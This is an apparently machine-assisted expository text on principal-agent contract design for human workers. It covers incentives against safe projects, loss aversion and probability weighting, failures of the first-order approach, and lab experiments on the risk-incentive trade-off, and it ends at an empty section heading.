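In *Initiative* (Chade and Swinkels, 2025), the agent can avoid risk by choosing a safe project, which needs no effort and usually produces a middling result. For example, an academic can write papers that are sure to get published, and a salesperson can call on clients who always place a small order. The principal wants her to take the risky project and work hard on it, but he sees only the result.

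The wage formula gets one more term:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·score(x) − η·f_s(x)/f(x)

Here f_s is the density of results under the safe project, f is the density under the risky project with the intended effort, and η is the multiplier on the constraint that the agent not prefer the safe project. The wage is lower for results typical of the safe project.

Suppose the worker in the three-result job, with utility √w and no floor, could get a fair result for certain without any effort. Her original wage of $144 for a fair result would give her a utility of 12 for doing nothing, compared with 10 for working. The principal therefore has to cut that wage to $100. To make up for the cut, he raises the wage for a poor result from $57.09 to $79.01 and the wage for a good result from $202.27 to $241.98. A poor result still suggests that she didn't work, but it also shows that she didn't choose the safe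 project.

Pay therefore falls in the middle and rises at both ends. Chade and Swinkels suggest this helps explain why chief executives get generous severance packages as well as options. They add that tolerating failure isn't enough, because an agent may also play safe when mediocre results pay too well.

The pattern has exceptions. If effort makes the safe project's typical results more likely, cutting the pay for them weakens the incentive to work. The principal may then have to punish the worst results more than before. In other cases, discouraging the safe project strengthens the incentive to work, and he can pay less for the best results. Chade and Swinkels give an example of each, along with a condition on the probabilities that rules both out.

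The need to discourage the safe project also changes how much effort the principal wants. In their examples, it usually adds most to the cost of inducing moderate effort, which produces many middling results. The principal therefore tends either to ask for more effort or to ask for less and perhaps settle for the safe project, a pattern they call "go big, or go home".

### Before adding or removing a cap

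A designer who wants to deter gambling has to pay enough for middling results, and one who wants to encourage initiative has to avoid paying too much for them. These aims can conflict, as the three-result job shows when a fair result is worth halfway between the other two:

| What the worker can choose besides effort | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or fair gambles | $57.09 | $144.00 | $202.27 | $149.93 |
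| A safe project | $79.01 | $100.00 | $241.98 | $152.59 |
| A safe project and fair gambles | $0 | $100.00 | $400.00 | $200.00 |

Each opportunity alone costs the principal less than $3, but together they cost him $50. Under the wages in the second row, the worker would take the safe project and then gamble with its result. To stop her, the principal has to make her utility linear in output, so that only average output matters to her, and steep enough that the small gain in average output from working is worth the effort.

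Suppose an employer has capped pay at the wage for a fair result, paying $44.44 for a poor result and $177.78 for anything better. The worker wouldn't gamble under this contract, but the safe project gives her a utility of 13.33 instead of 10. Removing the cap and going back to the wages in the first row wouldn't help, because the safe project would still give her 12. The employer has to lower the wage for a fair result as well as remove the cap.

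A cap does not always stop gambling either. The fund manager's pay could never exceed $150,000, and she gambled anyway, because the convex part of her contract was below the threshold. Her investors would do better to replace the jump with a gradual rise. A cap is useful against a manager who can keep increasing the size of her bets, as in Flor and colleagues' last example.

Before changing a cap, the designer needs to know whether the agent sees her interim results before choosing the risk, and whether extra risk raises or lowers the average result. He also needs to know what she would produce if she played safe, how large a loss she could cause, and whether she can borrow to make bigger bets. If he can't find out, limiting the size of her positions or her borrowing is probably safer than relying on the pay schedule alone.

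## When the agent's attitude to risk is not expected utility

Every agent so far, except Chaigneau's mean-variance executive, has maximised expected utility. An expected-utility agent weights each result by its true probability and dislikes risk only because each further dollar adds less to her utility. Her utility curve is almost straight over small sums, so she should hardly mind small gambles. But many people do mind them, and many of those people also buy lottery tickets.

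Economists explain this behaviour in two main ways. A loss-averse agent compares her pay with some reference point and minds falling short of it more than she enjoys exceeding it. An agent who weights probabilities acts as if some outcomes were more or less likely than they are. Either trait can make pay flat at the top even when better results are always stronger evidence of effort.

### What a small gamble costs a loss-averse agent

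Suppose a worker has an even chance of earning $100 or $200, and she values every dollar equally. She also compares the wage she gets with the wage she might have got, and losses count λ = 2 times as much as gains. If she earns $200, she is $100 ahead of the other wage, which had a one-half chance, so she feels a gain of $50. If she earns $100, she feels a loss of $50 for the same reason, and it counts as $100. On average, these comparisons reduce the value of the gamble by $25, so it is worth a certain $125 to her instead of $150.

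In general, if she gets a bonus b with probability G, her loss aversion costs her

(λ − 1)·G(1 − G)·b

This cost is proportional to the bonus. If the two wages differ by only $1, she still needs 25 cents to accept the risk. A worker with utility √w and about the same average wage would need about 0.04 cents.

The earlier argument against a cap relied on that second number because it assumed that a small gap between two wages adds almost no risk. But for a loss-averse agent, even a small gap has a real cost.

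### One bonus instead of many wages

In *Binary Payment Schemes*, Herweg, Muller and Weinschenk (2010) use this kind of loss aversion, in which the reference point is everything the agent expects she might earn. They find that the best contract has only two wages, even if the principal can distinguish many levels of performance.

A wage schedule can be described as a base wage plus a series of steps. Each step exposes the agent to some risk and gives her some reason to work, and both effects are proportional to the size of the step, whatever the other steps are. The principal therefore gets all the incentive he needs from the step that provides it most cheaply. Under ordinary risk aversion, each further unit of incentive costs more as a step gets larger, so he spreads the incentive over several steps.

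Suppose the worker in the three-result job, with the same odds as before, values money linearly apart from her loss aversion, and λ is 2. Effort costs her $44, and she could earn $100 elsewhere without effort. The cheapest contract pays $71.79 for a poor result and $184.62 for a fair or good one, or $162.05 on average. If the principal pays $10 more for a good result than for a fair one, and narrows the gap between poor and fair pay to keep her incentive the same, average pay rises by $1.78. Paying a bonus only for a good result would raise average pay to $214.40.

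The two-wage result assumes that the worker has no other reason to dislike risk. Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010), in *Web Appendix to Binary Payment Schemes*, also analyse agents who are both risk averse and loss averse. We can see how the two combine by giving the worker in the three-result job her original utility of √w, with an effort cost of 2 units, and applying loss aversion to her utility from pay:

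| λ | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | $57.09 | $144.00 | $202.27 | $149.93 |
| 1.1 | $55.05 | $158.23 | $196.08 | $152.73 |
| 1.25 | $53.10 | $181.94 | $181.94 | $156.17 |
| 2 | $76.00 | $191.72 | $191.72 | $168.57 |

The fair and good wages become equal once λ reaches about 1.24, so a little loss aversion is enough to cap pay in this job. With more possible results, some differences in pay would probably remain, because the principal would still want to punish very bad results more than mediocre ones.

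Even with only two wages, the principal may not set a simple performance target. If a few results are each quite likely, he may withhold the bonus for a fairly good one, or pay it for a fairly bad one, to get the overall chance of a bonus right. Herweg and colleagues find that he pays the bonus above a threshold when each result is very unlikely.

The argument also requires λ to be at most 2. Suppose λ is 3 and the principal offers a bonus only for a good result. Effort raises the chance of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.4, but it also makes the worker's pay less certain. The two effects cancel exactly, so no bonus of this kind, however large, would get her to work. A bonus for a fair or good result still would, because effort makes that bonus more certain as well as more likely.

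This limit may matter in practice. The worker also values the money itself, so at λ = 2 losing a dollar counts, overall, only 1.5 times as much as gaining one. A commonly used figure for that ratio is 2, which corresponds to λ = 3. Herweg and colleagues find that the principal can then gain by sometimes paying the bonus after a bad result. If he paid it half the time after a bad result, the worker's chance of a bonus would be 0.7 with effort and 0.55 without, and effort would again make her pay safer.

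### When the reference point is fixed

People may instead compare their pay with a set figure, such as last year's salary. In *Incentive design for reference-dependent preferences*, González-Jiménez (2024) studies reference points that are given from outside or involve no uncertainty. He finds that the best contract must include a bonus if the agent is loss averse, or if her sensitivity to gains and losses diminishes strongly enough as they grow.

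The first case follows from the wage formula. Let R be the reference wage, and let a dollar be worth λ units of utility to the agent below R and 1 unit above it. Giving her one more unit of utility then costs 1/λ dollars below R and 1 dollar above it. Let λ₀ be the multiplier that earlier sections wrote as λ. If pay has a floor below R and a ceiling above it, the principal pays the floor when λ₀ + μ·score is less than 1/λ, R when it is between 1/λ and 1, and the ceiling when it is greater than 1. Pay therefore jumps to R at some result.

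Diminishing sensitivity gives another reason for a jump in the wage. Suppose a shortfall of s dollars from the reference lowers the agent's utility by √s. A wage $25 below the reference then hurts half as much as a wage $100 below it, but saves the principal only a quarter as much. He can therefore impose the same average disappointment more cheaply by occasionally paying far below the reference than by often paying slightly below it, so he should avoid wages just below the reference.

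### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The loss-averse worker whose reference point is her own expectations can also be modelled as someone who is pessimistic about the odds. At λ = 2, she values a bonus b that she gets with probability G at b·G², so a 40% chance counts as 16%.

In Yaari's (1987) dual theory of choice, utility is linear in money, and all risk aversion comes from the agent giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, applies this idea to an agent with limited liability, keeping Innes's requirement that the slope of pay lie between zero and one.

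Let F(x|a) be the probability of output no higher than x under effort a, and let φ turn the true probability of doing better than x into the weight the agent gives it. Her value for a wage schedule, before subtracting the cost of effort, is

w(x_min) + ∫ φ(1 − F(x|a))·w′(x) dx

where x_min is the worst output. The slope w′(x) enters this expression linearly, and it enters the principal's expected payment linearly too. So he sets the slope at one of its two limits almost everywhere, and pay is either flat or rises one for one with output. Where he puts the steep part depends on the agent's kind of pessimism.

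Yamaguchi's first agent acts as if the worst output will occur with probability 1 − k, whatever she does, and otherwise believes the true odds. If she gets no more than she needs to sign, her expected pay is

Ū + c(a) + (1 − k)·∫ [1 − F(x|a)]·w′(x) dx

The last term is a premium on the part of her pay that varies, so the principal wants that part to be as small as possible on average. When the score is increasing, rewarding the best results gives the most incentive per dollar of expected pay, so he offers her a debt contract, with a flat wage up to some threshold. Innes's risk-neutral agent gets the same contract, but if she earns no surplus, many other contracts would cost the principal the same, whereas Yamaguchi's principal strictly prefers debt.

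The second agent ignores the top fraction q of possible outcomes. Money paid for those outcomes gives her no reason to work, so the principal stops raising pay there. The contract is then a capped bonus, possibly with a flat part at the bottom.

For example, suppose each step up in the three-result job is worth $200 to the principal and, as before, effort costs $44 and the worker could earn $100 by idling. The first row below has k = 0.8, and the second has q = 0.4.

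| How the worker is pessimistic | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the worst with probability 0.2 | $85.33 | $85.33 | $268.67 | $158.67 |
| Ignores the best 40% of outcomes | $85.33 | $173.33 | $173.33 | $155.73 |

In *The form of incentive contracts*, a risk-neutral agent's bonus is capped only if the critical ratio falls, which cannot happen when the score is increasing. Here the score is increasing and the odds are the same in both rows, so the cap comes from the agent's preferences alone.

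Yamaguchi's thesis proves the debt result but only outlines the argument for the cap. It also suggests that the flat-or-one-for-one pattern holds for every agent with this sort of risk aversion. The abstract of the later version, *Moral Hazard with a Dual Risk-Averse Agent*, reports both the debt and the cap as results but limits the pattern to a specific class of preferences, so the narrower claim is safer to use.

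The contract has a stretch where the wage rises one-for-one with output because the wage is not allowed to rise faster than output. Yamaguchi points out that without this limit, a lump-sum bonus above a threshold would cost the principal less. An ordinary employee never keeps a whole extra dollar of output, so for such an employee the theory supports something closer to Herweg and colleagues' single bonus.

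### Turning pay into a lottery

Pessimists give good outcomes too little weight, but many people give too much weight to good outcomes that are very unlikely. If a 10% chance feels like 25%, a 10% chance of $2.50 feels worth about 63 cents, although its average value is 25 cents. An employer could exploit this mistake by replacing a steady wage with a small chance of a large one.

González-Jiménez (2024), in *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities*, studies a contract that does so. Instead of paying t(y) for output y, the principal pays t(y)/r with probability r and nothing otherwise. The average payment for any given output stays the same. Let W(r) be the weight the agent gives to the probability r, and scale her utility so that it runs from 0 at zero pay to 1 at the highest possible pay, with that pay counted as one unit of money. González-Jiménez finds that the lottery motivates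 her more if

W(r) > u(r)

With linear utility, this requires only that she overweight r. If her utility is more curved, she has to overweight r by more, because her utility then rises less than proportionally with the prize.

He tested the idea on 172 students at Tilburg University, who added sets of five two-digit numbers in ten four-minute rounds. One group earned €0.25 for every correct sum. The other three groups earned money only from one, three or five rounds, which the computer picked at random after the work was done. Their rates were higher to compensate, so a correct sum earned about €0.25 on average in every group.

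| Rounds that counted | Pay per correct sum | Students | Average correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | €0.25 | 45 | 81.4 |
| Five | €0.50 | 44 | 83.8 |
| Three | €0.85 | 40 | 87.9 |
| One | €2.50 | 43 | 98.1 |

Students paid for one round in ten solved 20.6% more sums than those on the ordinary piece rate, a difference of half a standard deviation. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the piece-rate group, although González-Jiménez had expected the five-round contract to do worse.

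In the second half of the experiment, he measured the students' attitudes to risk by having them choose between lotteries. Their utility was close to linear, as expected with average earnings of less than €16. On average they treated a probability of 0.1 as 0.25, 0.3 as 0.36 and 0.5 as 0.48. This fits the results, because only the 10% contract used a probability that they greatly overweighted.

The individual data support the same explanation. Among students who didn't give small probabilities extra weight relative to middling ones, the 10% contract raised performance by about 6 sums, which could easily be chance. Among those who did, the effect was about 23 sums larger. González-Jiménez attributes this more to difficulty telling probabilities apart than to optimism. The students with one paid round were also ahead in the first round, before anyone could have earned enough to slow down.

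### What this does to the usual trade-off

The lottery in this experiment has nothing to do with effort. By the informativeness principle, it should only make the agent more expensive to employ. Here it got more work for the same pay per sum, so the principal did not have to choose between insurance and incentives. (Corgnet and co-authors, whose experiments come up later, test that trade-off more directly.)

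It is less clear that this would work for a salary. If a worker's utility is √w and she has no other income, the condition for a 10% lottery is W(0.1) > √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The weight of 0.25 is too low, but another curve that González-Jiménez fitted to the same choices gives a weight of about 0.34, which is just high enough. The students were also assigned to their contracts, so none of them had to decide whether to accept a job that would probably pay nothing.

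It also matters whether effort raises the size of the payment or the chance of getting it. Each correct sum made the students' possible prize larger. Now suppose effort raises the chance of a good result from 0.4 to 0.8, as in the day's job, and compare a certain $100 for a good result with a 10% chance of $1,000. The worker's chance of being paid in the lottery rises only from 4% to 8%. She overweights both numbers, so she also overvalues what she would get by idling. On the first of González-Jiménez's curves, the two contracts give her exactly the same incentive, worth about $23 of effort. On the second, the lottery raises it from about $14 to about $25. (His proof avoids this difficulty by multiplying the weight on the lottery by the weight on the result, but the weight on a combined probability generally isn't the product of the two.)

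González-Jiménez suggests that employers could get a similar effect from a bonus for hitting a production target that workers rarely reach. With a loss-averse worker this would be a bad choice, since in the three-result job the rare bonus cost the principal $52 more than the common one. An employer who sets a high target is therefore relying on his staff to overestimate small chances by enough to outweigh their dislike of disappointment. They may also stop overestimating once they have missed the target several months in a row, which an 80-minute experiment can't show.

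## Checking that the contract works

When effort varies continuously and the score is f_a/f, the wage formula deters only small deviations. It makes the agent's utility level at the intended effort, so that she gains nothing by working slightly less or slightly more. Economists call this shortcut the first-order approach. It fails if she would prefer a very different effort, such as none at all. (The jobs with two or three effort levels avoid the problem, because every alternative effort had its own constraint.)

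### An agent who would rather give up

In the earlier example from Azevedo and Wolff, the agent has log utility and $50,000 in savings, output is normally distributed, and the wage floor is zero. If the agent aims for an expected output of a, in thousands of dollars, the effort lowers her utility by a²/30,000. Here the principal wants an expected output of $100,000, and the standard deviation of output is $20,000.

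One agent's alternative to the contract would leave her as badly off as losing $1,000 of her savings. The formula gives her a contract that pays nothing until output reaches $59,000 and then 46 cents of each further dollar. Another agent could earn a guaranteed $10,000 elsewhere, and her contract pays 55 cents of each dollar of output above $38,000. The table shows what each contract is worth to the agent after accounting for her effort, expressed as a guaranteed change in her wealth.

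| Expected output she aims for | Poor alternative | $10,000 alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 |
| $25,000 | −$900 | $600 |
| $50,000 | −$2,300 | $3,400 |
| $75,000 | −$1,900 | $8,000 |
| $100,000 | −$1,000 | $10,000 |
| $125,000 | −$2,500 | $8,000 |

The payoff of the agent with the poor alternative peaks twice, at the intended effort and at no effort. Under the formula, she gains nothing by working slightly less than intended, but she is $1,000 better off making no effort, so she signs the contract and does nothing.

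This contract fails because the formula doesn't account for the agent's option to sign, make no effort and keep her savings. Working has to leave her better off than that.

It can fail even more badly. Azevedo and Wolff's own version has a standard deviation of $50,000. If the agent's alternatives are so poor that the participation constraint is slack, and the principal still wants her to aim for $100,000, the formula's contract pays nothing until output reaches $124,000 and then about $2.05 for each further dollar. Working as intended is then as bad for the agent as losing $4,700, while aiming for $75,000 or $125,000 is only as bad as losing about $3,900. Her utility is level at the intended effort because it has a local minimum there.

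Mirrlees found the problem in the 1970s, and Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, go through his counterexample. The principal chooses a number x, and the agent then chooses y to maximise

x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²)

This function has a peak near y = −1, with a height of about x, and another near y = 1, with a height of about 1. The principal wants x close to 2 and y close to 1. If he requires only that the agent's utility have zero slope at her chosen y, the best choice appears to be x = 1.99, with the agent at y = 0.895. But at x = 1.99 the other peak is almost twice as high, so the agent chooses y = −0.98. The best the principal can do is x = 1, where the agent is indifferent between the peaks and picks y = 0.957. That point doesn't satisfy the optimality conditions of the simplified problem, so searching through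 all their solutions would not find it. Bai and colleagues repair the method by applying the conditions only to changes in x that keep the agent on the peak near y = 1, which in this example are reductions.

### Rogerson's and Jewitt's conditions

The first-order approach is safe if the agent's expected utility is concave in her effort, because a concave function has only one peak. *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Rogerson, 1985) gives two conditions that together guarantee concavity: the score increases with the result, and F(x|a), the chance of a result no better than x, is convex in effort for every x. The second condition means that each additional unit of effort reduces the chance of a bad result by no more than the previous unit did.

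To see why this works, let v(x) be the utility of the wage after result x. Integration by parts gives

E[v(x) | a] = v(x_max) − ∫ v′(x)·F(x|a) dx

where x_max is the best possible result. An increasing score makes pay rise with the result, so v′ is never negative. If every F(x|a) is convex in a, the right-hand side is concave, and subtracting a convex cost of effort keeps it concave.

This argument allows any wage that never falls as the result improves, including one with a floor, but its condition on F is hard to meet. Chaigneau and colleagues point out that if output is effort plus noise, F is convex in effort only if the density of the noise keeps rising up to the highest value the noise can take. A bell curve doesn't meet this requirement. Conlon (2009), in *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multi-Signal Principal-Agent Problems*, notes that the condition must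 also fail when the signal becomes very accurate. In that case, the chance of falling short of x stays near one until effort gets close to x, and then drops sharply, so it isn't convex in effort.

Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the convexity condition too restrictive and replaced it. Conlon's *Supplement* to his 2009 paper sets out Jewitt's conditions for a single result:

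- the score is increasing and concave in the result
- the agent's utility is concave in 1/u′, which is Jung's condition on prudence
- for every level b, the average shortfall of the result below b falls as effort rises, but by less and less.

The first two conditions make the agent's utility from the wage concave in the result. Any increasing concave function is close to a sum of simple functions, each of which rises up to some b and is flat after it. The third condition makes the average of each simple function concave in effort, so the average of the sum is concave too. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, compares this to ranking gambles, where ranking two gambles for everyone who likes money takes a stronger condition than ranking them for everyone who also dislikes risk.

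The machine repairman's contract meets all of Jewitt's conditions but violates Rogerson's for long runs, because the chance that his machine fails before time x, 1 − exp(−x/a), is convex in his effort a only for x below 2a. Under the best wage, an effort of a′ gives him an expected utility of a′ + ½ − a′², which has a single peak at the intended effort of ½.

Jewitt's argument fails when a wage floor binds. Pay is then flat up to a threshold and rises after it, so the agent's utility from pay is no longer concave in output. Chaigneau and colleagues say that the standard conditions therefore can't be used with limited liability for common output distributions, and they derive a new condition. Removing the floor doesn't always solve the problem. Azevedo and Wolff observe that log utility with normal output meets Jewitt's conditions on shape, but that without a floor no best contract exists,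 because the principal can always do better with more severe penalties, as in Mirrlees's argument.

### A better outside option removes the second peak

Azevedo and Wolff prove that, for a given intended effort, the first-order approach works whenever the agent's outside option is good enough. They argue that earlier economists asked for too much by seeking conditions under which it works for every outside option. Any such condition has to exclude ordinary cases such as log utility with normally distributed output, where the approach fails if the outside option is very poor.

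The main argument requires a strictly convex cost of effort and enough risk aversion. Constant absolute risk aversion qualifies, and so does constant relative risk aversion above 1 if the agent's savings are small enough. Separate arguments cover log utility and lower risk aversion, but there are counterexamples for a risk-neutral agent.

They also need a regular lower tail, meaning that the density f(x|a) is convex in effort for very bad results. The first units of effort then reduce the chance of such results the most. With normal output, this condition holds for any output more than one standard deviation below the lowest expected output the agent could choose.

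The proof relies on a better outside option lowering the threshold at which pay starts. In the two contracts above, the threshold falls from $59,000 to $38,000. If the threshold didn't move, the growing gap between ordinary pay and the floor would eventually give the agent more incentive than she needs. Once the threshold is far enough into the lower tail, the flat part of the contract no longer creates a second peak. The curvature that remains above the tail is too small to outweigh the convex cost of effort.

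The theorem doesn't specify how good the outside option has to be, and the proof is very conservative. In the version with a standard deviation of $50,000, the regular part of the tail is output below −$50,000, so the proof applies only when the agent gets some pay even after a large loss. But if the principal wants an expected output of $100,000, solving the example shows that an outside option of about $1,200 is enough for the approach to work, and pay then starts at an output of about $80,000.

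If the principal can also choose the effort, the cutoff is often even lower. Azevedo and Wolff plot the best contracts for outside options from −$1,000 to $50,000. The first-order approach fails at −$1,000 but works at every positive value they plot.

The same pattern holds in the 25 combinations that Azevedo and Wolff tested, which include discrete results and relative risk aversion from 0.25 to 2. Except with Student's t noise, the approach works for every outside option above a cutoff. That cutoff is at most slightly above what the agent would get if the principal could ignore the participation constraint. So the contracts to worry about are those in which that constraint is slack or barely binds.

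In one of the exceptions, the noise follows a Student's t distribution with 1.15 degrees of freedom and a scale of $20,000. The score is lowest when output is about $21,000 below its expected level. When output is $100,000 too low, the score is only 40% as bad, so the contract punishes a slight shortfall more than giving up. The approach then often fails even when the agent's outside option is good.

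These experiments are good evidence when the noise is ordinary, but they all use a quadratic cost of effort. Some jobs have a cost of getting started, or returns that increase with effort. Chaigneau and colleagues give the example of an academic who considers staying at home for the day, not leaving the office a minute early. They also study the case opposite to Rogerson's, where the chance of a result below x is concave in effort. In that case, if the score is increasing and the principal wants the highest effort, the only deviation that matters is the jump to no effort, so the model with two effort levels is exactly right.

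### Finding the contract by computer

When the first-order approach fails, the principal can add the missing constraints one at a time. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm works as follows for a given intended effort a₀.

1. Find the cheapest contract that satisfies the participation constraint and deters small deviations. The wage formula reduces this to finding λ and μ.
2. Calculate the agent's expected utility under this contract at other efforts, and find the effort she likes best.
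3. If she gains more than a tiny amount by switching to that effort, add a constraint that makes her at least as well off at a₀. Like any other temptation, it adds its own term to the wage formula.
4. Solve again, starting from the previous multipliers, and repeat until no deviation is worthwhile.

Step 2 shows that the agent with the poor alternative would rather do nothing. The added constraint makes working worth at least as much to her as keeping her savings. The new contract is almost the same as if her alternative were worth exactly zero. It starts paying at about $57,000 instead of $59,000, and then pays 47 cents of each dollar. Average pay rises from about $19,000 to $20,400.

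The algorithm takes about 3 to 14 milliseconds to find the cheapest contract for a given effort. It is fast because it solves for a few multipliers instead of a separate wage for every result, and it often stops after the first round. Azevedo and Wolff compare it with two earlier calculations in which the principal also chooses the effort. In 2004, Edward Simpson Prescott reported 51 minutes for a problem with normal output, and a 2010 study of executive pay reported several hours per solution. The new algorithm solves similar problems with normal output in 93 to 356 milliseconds, though part of the difference comes from faster computers.

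The procedure isn't guaranteed to finish, because the agent has infinitely many possible efforts and each round adds only one. As a fallback, Azevedo and Wolff divide results and efforts into a grid and choose utilities instead of wages, as Hart and Grossman did. This takes 230 to 240 milliseconds and is certain to find the cheapest contract, but only for the problem on the grid. The wages it gives for very rare results are unreliable, since changing them hardly affects the total cost, so an employer shouldn't draw conclusions from a strange wage at the edge of the solution.

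*A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) offers a more analytical method for problems with an increasing score. According to Azevedo and Wolff, the method adds the alternative effort that is hardest to deter, and it works well in special cases such as γ = ½.

### When effort shifts the range of results

In the examples so far, the first-order approach accepted contracts that don't work. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) shows that the approach can also reject the best contract when effort changes which results are possible.

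Suppose a salesperson's sales are her effort a plus a random amount that has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Effort costs her a²/2. She and her employer are risk neutral, she can get 1 elsewhere, and her pay can't be negative. Total surplus is a + 1 − a²/2, which is highest at a = 1.

The employer offers a bonus of 1.5 for sales of at least 1. If her effort a is at least 1, she is certain to reach the quota, and her utility is 1.5 − a²/2. If a is less than 1, she reaches the quota with probability exp(−(1 − a)), and her utility is 1.5·exp(−(1 − a)) − a²/2. Her best choice is an effort of 1, which gives her a utility of 1. The employer keeps 0.5, as much as if he could observe her effort, so no other contract would leave him with more.

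The agent's utility has a single peak, at an effort of 1, but the peak is a sharp corner. Utility rises by 0.5 per unit of effort just below the peak and falls by 1 per unit just above it. Since the slope is never zero there, the first-order approach rules the contract out.

The shortcut rules out every quota with a bonus. A slope of zero requires her expected bonus to equal a, which would leave her with a − a²/2. That is never more than ½, so she wouldn't sign. An economist who relied on the shortcut would therefore conclude that a commission is better. The best commission here is 73% of sales, which produces an effort of only 0.73 and leaves the employer with 0.46.

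Jiang replaces the slope condition with a limit on what any contract can achieve. Each dollar of expected pay adds at most the highest score to the agent's marginal reward for effort. If u is the agent's utility after her effort cost, her expected pay is c(a) + u when she is risk neutral, so any positive effort requires

highest score ≥ c′(a) / (c(a) + u)

The employer picks the best combination of a and u that passes this test, then looks for a contract that delivers it. If a quota with a bonus delivers it, that contract is optimal. The method suits simple contracts with risk-neutral agents. It matters most for sales plans, because economists have often used the first-order approach to compare bonuses with commissions.

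### A checklist

1. Existence. A best contract may not exist unless pay has a floor or the score has a lower limit. On a computer, a warning sign is that the lowest wage keeps falling and the contract keeps getting cheaper as the grid extends to worse results.

2. Large deviations. Calculate the agent's expected utility at every effort from none to the most she could make, and look for other peaks. Include things she might do instead of the job, such as a pet project. If effort changes which results are possible, compare utilities directly, because the slope can miss a corner.

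3. Participation. Check that she would sign, using the effort she would really choose. If the constraint is slack, go back to the second check, because that is where the first-order approach is most likely to fail.

4. The assumed noise. Keep the contract fixed and change the distribution. The contract for the agent with the $10,000 alternative assumes a standard deviation of $20,000. If it is really $50,000, she aims for about $87,000 instead of $100,000. Then try fatter tails, and solve for the best contract again. If the wages for extreme results change a lot while those for ordinary results barely move, the extreme wages depend mostly on the assumed tails, about which the principal probably has little data.

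## Do riskier jobs carry weaker incentives?

In the linear model, the agent's best share of output is 1/(1 + rkσ²). Other things equal, the share should be lower when output is noisier (σ²) or the agent is more risk averse (r).

Not all models predict that riskier jobs carry weaker incentives. In the linear model, noise lowers the share only by making the principal ask for less effort. In the day's job with two results, the principal had to offer a larger bonus to get the same effort when a good result was weaker evidence of effort. A principal who found this too expensive would pay a flat wage, so across many such jobs the bonus might grow with noise and then disappear. Haubrich found similar reversals as risk aversion rises, as did Jullien and colleagues.

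The effect of noise on incentives also depends on the agent's preferences. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, work out how noise changes the best linear contract under three theories of choice. If the agent maximises expected utility, noise lowers her share when she is risk averse, does not change it when she is risk neutral and raises it when she likes risk. If she weights probabilities, noise can lower her share even when she likes risk. If she cares about the mean, variance and skewness of her pay, noise that occasionally brings a large gain can raise her share even when she dislikes risk.

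### Principals who set the piece rate

Corgnet and Hernán-González ran the first laboratory test in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (2019). Each principal offered an agent a fixed wage plus a share of what she produced by adding numbers. In some sessions chance also affected the agent's output, and the experimenters insured the principals against this risk so that the principals could act as if risk neutral. Principals in these sessions offered higher fixed pay and a lower piece rate, as the linear model predicts. Corgnet and colleagues put the fall in the piece rate at 8.1%, about a third of a standard deviation.

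More surprisingly, the agents produced substantially more when output was noisy, even though their incentives were weaker. In the linear model, noise doesn't affect effort once the share is set. Loss aversion could explain the difference, because an agent who hates earning less than she expects may work harder to guard against bad luck.

In *An experimental investigation of the 'tenuous trade-off' between risk and incentives* (Chowdhury and Karakostas, 2020), 360 students played employers and employees. An employee chose an effort level from 5 to 10 instead of doing real work. An effort of e cost her e² units of experimental money and earned the employer 50e. In the noisy sessions, the piece rate applied to her effort plus a random number with a variance of 2.5.

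Employers offered an average piece rate of 16.51 without noise and 14.41 with it, a fall of 12.7%. The predicted fall was a third, from 20 to 13.35. In a further treatment, where employers bore the noise as well, the average was 15.38, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

The prediction of a third is doubtful, so the observed 12.7% is less disappointing than it looks. The prediction assumes a risk aversion of 0.549 per unit of experimental money, and each unit was worth 2 pence. At the predicted piece rate, noise gives the employee's pay a standard deviation of about 42 pence. By the model's formula, someone that risk averse would give up about £2.45 to avoid this noise. If risk aversion is below 0.3, which is still extreme, the same formula gives a piece rate above 20. But a piece rate of 20 is enough to induce the maximum effort of 10, so a profit-maximising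 employer should offer 20 with or without noise. Chowdhury and Karakostas advise caution about the exact numbers. The employers in their experiment moved in the predicted direction, but probably not for the reason in the model. They may have felt that someone exposed to more luck should get more of her pay for certain.

The evidence on risk aversion is weaker still. Chowdhury and Karakostas assume that employers expect employees to be about as risk averse as they are, and report that more risk-averse employers offered lower piece rates. But in their regressions, this pattern appears mainly outside the treatment in which only the employee bore the noise. Within that treatment, where it should in theory be strongest, the pattern disappears or reverses, depending on the measure of risk aversion.

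### Agents who choose for themselves

Dohmen, Non and Stolp (2021), in *Reference Points and the Tradeoff between Risk and Incentives*, let the agents pick their own contracts. Participants repeatedly typed the digits from 1 to 9 in order for five minutes. They learned how many sequences they had completed and then chose how to be paid for another five minutes. The menu ran from high fixed pay with a low piece rate to low fixed pay with a high piece rate. Depending on the treatment, chance then raised or lowered their output by up to 100%, by up to 40%, or not at all.

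More risk-averse participants chose lower piece rates, as predicted. But riskier output didn't lower the average piece rate. Fast typists chose lower rates when output was risky, and slow typists chose higher ones.

Dohmen and colleagues suspected that people had an earnings target. Suppose a slow typist would earn €6 without shocks and wants at least €8. If most of her pay is fixed, she may fall short even if a shock doubles her output, whereas a high piece rate gives her a chance of reaching €8. A fast typist who expects to earn €12 has more reason to protect her earnings.

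A second experiment tested this by changing the target. Participants had an even chance of being paid by the piece rate they chose or getting a fixed sum. They learned which applied just before choosing, so those on the piece rate knew what sum they had missed. When that sum was low, noise led them to choose lower piece rates. When it was high, noise tended to lead them to choose higher ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard prediction therefore seems to hold for people who see their likely earnings as a gain. The experiment casts doubt on it for people who see them as a loss, but doesn't establish that the opposite is true.

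### The lowest fixed pay an agent will accept

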